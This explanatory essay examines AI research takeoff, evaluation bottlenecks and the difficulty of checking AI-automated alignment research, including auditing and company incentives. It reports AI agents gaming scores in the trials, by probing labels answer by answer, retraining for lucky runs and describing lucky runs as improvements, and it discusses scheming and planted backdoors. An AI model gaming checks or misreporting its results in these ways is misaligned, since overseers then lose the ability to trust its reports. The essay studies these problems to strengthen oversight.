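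A doubling of the pace of research fits several of the models. At an elasticity of 0.5, the pace would double if AI had made half of the cost of research free and evaluation capacity had stayed the same, in which case easier idea generation would bring no further gains. A doubling could also occur early in an explosion. But it is hard to reconcile with very strong bottlenecks. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, AI would have to make 80 percent of research costs free to double the pace, which seems implausible while every experiment still needs expensive processors. Either tasks in AI research replace each other more easily than tasks in the wider economy, or AI has also reduced the resources that evaluation requires. In TasteVal, the best model chose experiments efficiently, which gives some support to the second explanation.

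In its second report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR found that models' time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

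Ord argues that a time horizon resembles the engineering concept of mean time between failures. If a model fails at a constant rate, a one-hour horizon means a 50 percent chance of failure in each hour, and a 27-hour horizon means about a 2.5 percent chance in each hour. As that chance approaches zero, the horizon approaches infinity, but that would only show the model is perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still be poor at learning from few examples or producing original ideas.

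The tasks with 27-hour horizons have answers that METR can check, and the Anthropic estimate also covers well-specified tasks, so both findings come from work where evaluation is least likely to be the bottleneck. But METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which is some evidence that progress isn't confined to tasks that are easy to check.

Measuring the models is becoming an evaluation problem too, because a skilled person has to do each task to establish how long it takes. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, a 27-hour horizon today would become 270 hours in a year and 2,700 hours in two. A person working full-time would need well over a year to attempt one 2,700-hour task.

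AI could improve very fast without the economy doing the same, so none of this contradicts Jones and Tonetti's slower calibration. A chart in Charles Jones's slides shows that information technology's share of American output has stayed at only a few percent since the 1980s, even though computers have improved enormously. As computing became cheaper, people used far more of it but didn't spend a much larger share of their income on it.

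### Holding, automating or skipping

One possibility is that the evaluation limit holds, in which case takeoff would start with a burst and then slow down. Suppose generation accounted for half of a field's costs and the elasticity of substitution between generation and evaluation was 0.5. Free ideas would then double output once. If evaluation capacity grew by 10 percent a year after that, so would output, regardless of any changes in the AI systems proposing ideas. Backlogs would grow and budgets would shift towards testing.

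AI might instead take over evaluation. Proof checkers already verify formal proofs, and models that choose experiments well have begun to take over evaluation in parts of AI research. Each task that AI takes over raises the limit that evaluation places on progress, and takeoff becomes explosive if AI takes over the rest quickly enough. One sign of this would be a shrinking delay between a proposal and a result that other researchers can rely on, not a rising number of proposals.

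Researchers under pressure might also skip the checks. Suppose an AI company considers 100 changes to its training methods each year, and each seems to improve its models by 1 percent. Only 80 actually do, and the other 20 make the models worse. The company can either check half of the changes properly or adopt all of them unchecked.

| | Progress the company measures | True progress, if a bad change costs 1% | True progress, if a bad change costs 3% |
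|---|---|---|---|
| Checks 50 and adopts the 40 good ones | 1.49 times | 1.49 times | 1.49 times |
| Adopts all 100 unchecked | 2.70 times | 1.81 times | 1.21 times |

Skipping the checks speeds up progress if a bad change does little harm, but slows it if a bad change sets progress back by more than about 2 percent. The company that skips them measures the same 2.70-fold progress either way, so it can't tell which situation it is in. Such a takeoff would look faster than one with proper checks until the earlier errors spoiled a test, and people would then have to work out which of the 100 changes had spoiled it. In Epoch AI's test, the agents that picked out lucky training runs and described them as improvements made this kind of error. Skipping checks can also leave unsafe behaviour undetected, which is more serious than lost time.

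All three could happen at once in the same company. Its mathematicians might rely on Lean while its hardware engineers wait months for new chips and its programmers release code no human has read.

### Why takeoff may be uneven

The time a check takes limits how often researchers can build on what they have learned. The next table assumes that each round of testing improves a technology by 10 percent in every field, and that improvements never get harder to find.

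| Time per round | Example | Improvement in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One week | A small machine-learning experiment | 142 times |
| One month | A moderately large training run | 3.1 times |
| Four months | A thousand battery cycles | 1.33 times |
| Two years | A clinical trial | 1.05 times |

Real gains would shrink as the easy improvements ran out, especially in the fields with weekly rounds. But the differences between fields are so large that AI capabilities in code and mathematics could easily take off while batteries and medicines improved at about their present pace. The way companies train AI widens the gap. As Ord points out, much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and performance may level off where no such check exists.

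Fast fields will help slow ones somewhat, because better selection raises the gain per round. If AI doubled that gain from 10 to 20 percent, a technology with two-year rounds would improve by about 10 percent a year instead of 5. That would help patients a lot, but it isn't a takeoff. A takeoff would require much shorter tests, perhaps because simulations were accurate enough to replace most trials or because regulators accepted earlier signs that a drug works.

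Charles Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking a single link can be enough to do great damage. A new drug needs a good target, a safe molecule, several trials and a regulator's approval. But someone using AI to break into a bank needs only one flaw in the bank's software, and often finds out within seconds whether the attack worked.

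## Checking automated research on AI safety

Like a bank under such an attack, people who want to make an AI system safe have to deal with every serious flaw. AI companies hope to hand much of that work to AI as well. They are most interested in automating alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

The plan assumes that AI can produce useful safety research, that people can tell good research from bad, and that they can check it as fast as AI produces it. Trials in 2026 give good evidence that AI can produce useful work, at least when a computer can score it. It is much less certain that people can judge the rest, or do so quickly enough.

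### Nine agents and a weak teacher

If AI becomes smarter than people, they will have to train systems whose answers they can't fully judge. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents a small version of this problem. The agents had to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one, which were often wrong. Their score was

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (best possible − weak teacher),

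where "best possible" is how well the strong model does after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the best possible is 80 percent, a student that reaches 70 percent has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers, working at Anthropic, spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 97 percent in five days for about $18,000. They worked a combined 800 hours, far more than two people can in a week, but at $22 an hour they were still much cheaper.

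The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and when the researchers blocked one method, the agents found others. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so they found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. They trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. On a mathematics dataset, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could ignore the teacher.

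The best method also worked on the mathematics and coding datasets, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues also tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect that they applied the method badly, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with. The 97 percent result is therefore much better evidence that agents can raise a score than that they have made progress on supervising smarter AI.

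### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

A second trial, in August, had better protection against gaming. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the retrained models on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and nobody told them about a further, hidden benchmark.

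According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. These last two results are much better evidence of real improvement than a high score on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing for.

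The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. But the human figure averages six proposals, while the agents' figure averages the final results of several runs, each of which kept the best of many attempts. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, a far smaller lead. The humans never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

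The test for side effects was fairly weak. A method failed only if a capability score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The retrained models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and still passed. A company would probably not accept a drop that large in a product.

A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, an agent had retrained the same model to try to get a better score by luck. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. However, copies of one model may miss the same problems, as panels of AI judges do, so the true number could be higher.

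Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent in about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scored 72 percent. This is impressive, but the score came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive the heavy training on other tasks that a commercial model goes through. Another version of the paper has a more modest and more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

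### Is checking easier than doing?

Both trials had a score, so people hardly had to judge the research themselves. Jan Leike, who worked on the April trial, had already argued that people could judge such research. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written when he was at OpenAI, he says evaluation is easier than generation in most fields. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. If alignment research is similar, people could let AI do the research and spend their time checking it.

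Leike's most relevant example is peer review. Writing a paper for the NeurIPS conference takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77 percent of decisions. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed on 62.5 percent. The reviewers clearly did better than chance, though perhaps by less than the 77 percent figure suggests, and both committees could be wrong about a paper they agreed on.

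He also gives exceptions. Buyers of food supplements can't tell whether the pills contain what the label promises, so poor products flood the market. Someone could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who has never heard of the technique could miss it. When it isn't safe to run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than making sure it is harmless.

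The researcher John Wentworth thinks such exceptions are normal. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. One reply is that a customer doesn't have to accept every program. A company could similarly refuse safety research that it can't follow and ask for something simpler. It would lose some good research but avoid relying on work that nobody understands.

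That doesn't help when flawed work looks simple and correct. A second AI system could search for the flaws, since people can usually confirm a real flaw once somebody points it out. But confirming the flaws the second system reports doesn't show there are no others, and a safety decision depends on whether any serious ones remain.

Wentworth's main worry is that people who delegate alignment research to an AI won't understand the subject well enough to be good clients. He expects them to be much like the client in the comedy sketch that opens *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. That client doesn't know enough to ask for something possible or to recognize a good answer. People delegating alignment research couldn't fix this by trial and error, because they wouldn't notice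 the errors. Wentworth advises them to learn more about alignment themselves, since even partial understanding helps.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says that most things in his house, from the keyboard to the fridge, probably have flaws he would have paid to avoid if he had known about them. A slightly bad keyboard does little harm, and people get enormous value from goods and services they can't fully check. But his argument requires only one exception. If a system must have some property for people to survive it, and nobody can verify that property, then checking everything else is not enough.

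Leike reasonably replies that if people can't recognize a solution to the alignment problem, human researchers can't solve it either, because whoever found the solution could never convince anyone else. But people usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, and much less reason to think so of an AI system.

### Results and arguments

How well people can check safety research also depends on the kind of research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts this research by how people evaluate it.

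| How people judge the work | Example in safety research |
|---|---|
| They see whether a number improves | Making a model deceive people less often on a benchmark |
| They run experiments and test predictions | Finding out whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere |
| They think about the arguments | Deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a model is safe |

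Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental research, because people have a good record of evaluating sciences such as physics and biology. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can look inside an AI model and repeat an experiment as often as they like. He is much less confident about work that people can judge only by thinking about it. Philosophers and forecasters often disagree for decades, and nobody can settle their disagreements with an experiment.

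*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* gives the example of a 2021 debate about how suddenly AI would take off. Well-informed people couldn't tell which side was right, so they would have had just as much trouble grading an AI system's contribution to the debate.

Carlsmith's solution is to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of judging arguments. People can test a method of judging on questions whose answers they already know, so this isn't circular. But he accepts that a safety case, the argument that a particular system is safe enough, always requires some judgment about how the evidence fits together, though better experiments can make that judgment easier.

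In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team at Anthropic had spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks without clear answers and had made little progress. He thinks decisions requiring research taste take up only a small part of his team's time. If those decisions take 5 percent of the time and AI does everything else instantly, the research could go 20 times as fast. The greater danger is that a mistake in one of those decisions, such as choosing the wrong thing to measure, could spoil the rest of the work.

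### Helping people judge

Researchers have tried using AI to improve people's judgment, an approach called scalable oversight. In an early OpenAI experiment that Leike describes, people found 50 percent more flaws in a text when an AI model wrote criticisms for them. The model was no better than people at the task, and Leike suggests that the people may not have been very careful without it. Such a model can help people who aren't paying enough attention, but the experiment couldn't show whether AI can help people judge work they don't understand.

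Debate is meant to help a person judge answers from AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and the person decides which is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without any help. However, the debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. Debaters arguing about whether a future AI system will behave well would have no such text to quote from.

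Carlsmith suggests a harder test, in which physicists who don't know string theory use AI to reproduce recent results in the field that the AI has never seen. Specialists could then check their answers.

Even if debate works on single questions, somebody has to combine the answers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). They warn that ten such papers may be much weaker evidence than they seem if they all share an assumption.

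Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an AI system is scheming, before any research is done. Each paper then runs one test, which a harmless system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the papers are independent, ten passes reduce the chance that the system is scheming to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the papers share a false assumption, in which case every system passes every test. After ten passes, the chance that the system is scheming is still about 9 percent. Passes in a thousand more papers that rely on the same assumption would leave it at about 9 percent, even if each paper's reasoning was correct given that assumption.

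Bowkis and colleagues say that existing forms of debate and similar methods don't handle this well because they were mostly designed for claims that break down into separate logical steps. Money for safety research would therefore often be better spent testing a shared assumption than producing another paper that relies on it.

### A thousand results a month

Checking also has to keep pace with the research. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 safety results a month and people can check 50 a month. Checking one month's results would take 20 months, and another 20,000 would arrive in the meantime.

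If people instead check 50 results at random each month, they have a 5 percent chance of catching any particular flawed result. If ten of the thousand are flawed, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. This assumes a check never misses a flaw. If checks miss half the flaws, the chance falls to about 22 percent.

Finding no flaws in a sample is only weak reassurance about the rest. If 60 of a thousand results were flawed, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 4 percent of the time.

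People can do much better by starting with the decision they have to make. If a safety case relies on 100 of the thousand results, and flawed results are as likely to be included as sound ones, there is about a 65 percent chance that it relies on at least one of the ten flawed results. If it relies on only 50, people can check them all. Bowkis and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide which results matter most, and if an AI system does this, people are relying on its judgment again.

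The August trial shows why people would still want AI to help. If each of the 1,601 methods took an hour to check, one person would need about 40 weeks. Chen and colleagues instead had AI monitors approve each method's code before it ran. Agents also had to write a short paper explaining each method before they saw its results, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Such rules make each human check quicker, which may help as much as hiring more people.

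Few people are available to check automated safety research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that safety teams made up less than 5 percent of staff at each of the five large AI companies it covers, and less than 1 percent at one of them.

The flaws may also become harder to spot. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 arguments, 100 of them flawed, and reviewers catch 90 of the flawed ones. If the company trains the system to win the reviewers' approval, the system may stop making those 90 mistakes. The research would be better overall, but the ten remaining mistakes would be the ones that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make some mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI system testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested.

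### An uneven race

People who make AI more capable can usually see quickly whether a change worked, because they can train a model and measure its score. Safety researchers can't put a powerful system in charge of something dangerous to see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to use substitutes, such as simulated situations or weaker models. They then have to judge how well the results apply to powerful systems in real situations. This is a particularly serious case of the measurability gap, in which AI can do work that people don't have the resources to verify.

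Some safety tests also take longer. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train, but they expect some serious failures to appear only after an AI agent has worked for days. In 30 days, one processor could complete 1,440 half-hour tests but only ten three-day ones. Alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, even if AI were equally good at both kinds of research.

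Carlsmith gives two reasons why the race may be less uneven than this suggests. AI systems that cheat on tests or flatter their users also hinder capability research, so companies have strong commercial reasons to solve those problems. Many alignment experiments also need much less computing power than training a more capable model. However, researchers can retry a failed capability experiment, while a company that wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

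Slow evaluation can even make AI development safer if companies wait for it. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, and a proper safety assessment takes six. If it waits for each assessment and carries out one at a time, it can release a new model only every six months, which gives governments and everyone else longer to adapt to each one. If it doesn't wait, two newer models will be in use by the time the first assessment is finished.

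Delaying a model's public release to assess it works only if the company also delays using it internally. Otherwise the company could let the model do AI research, and capabilities would keep improving during the assessment. The delay is more useful if researchers spend it improving their tests. A company that waits may lose customers to competitors that release sooner.

### When skipping the check pays

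A company can have a financial reason to skip a safety check whose benefit to society far exceeds its cost. Suppose a check delays a release by a month, which costs the company $1 billion in profit, but reduces by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would cost the public $500 billion. On average, the check prevents $5 billion of harm. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, however bad the accident, so the check is worth at most $500 million to it, half of what it costs.

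Making companies liable for the harm they cause would help, but in this example even full liability would not be enough, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. Compulsory insurance could partly make up for this if insurers charged less to companies that did the checks. Another option is to penalize companies for skipping the check, whether or not an accident follows. A penalty above $500 million would make the check worthwhile for the company in this example.

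Competition makes the temptation stronger, because a company loses more from a month's delay when a rival is about to release a similar model. The company's safety staff may also find it hard to insist on a delay that their employer wants to avoid, which is one argument for outside auditors.

### How much can auditors check?

Outside review of AI companies' safety claims is still new. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) came with one internal review and one by METR, which also measures AI time horizons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk from AI agents the companies use internally. A rule about public releases would miss this kind of use.

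METR (2026) published its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, about three months after the report. At the pace METR measured in November, AI time horizons grow by about 75% in that time, so a review can be out of date by the time it appears.

Auditors also depend on the companies for evidence. In an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) relied partly on unpublished material that Anthropic chose to share. Such an auditor can judge the evidence it receives but may not know what is missing.

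The report under review may also still be changing, and each updated review takes more of the auditors' time. METR reviewed the February report, then updated its review in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's public version. It promised another update if the final changes affected its opinions.

Requiring every leading AI company to hire outside auditors would greatly expand this kind of checking, but there may not be enough qualified people to do it well. Hiring an auditor also doesn't oblige a company to wait for the auditor's conclusions.

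Public testing facilities could give auditors and academics the computing power to repeat companies' experiments. Repeating research like the August trial would take little computing. Training all 1,601 methods again would take about 800 processor-hours, or one working day on 100 processors. Testing the most powerful models would be much harder, because a facility would need access to the models and strong security to prevent theft. Any such facility would also need its own experts to judge whether the tests measured the right thing.

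Planted errors could be used to test auditors. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another tries to find them with AI help. The share of planted errors the second team misses would give a rough estimate of how many errors a real audit misses. If auditors found only half of the planted errors, they would have good reason to be cautious about an audit that found no errors.

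None of these measures slows a company that can go ahead before the checks are finished. A government could instead require an auditor's approval before a company releases a much more capable model or uses it for AI research. Delays would then cost companies money, giving them a strong reason to pay for more auditors and better tests. They would also have a reason to look for lenient auditors, so a public body would probably have to choose the auditors and set their fees.
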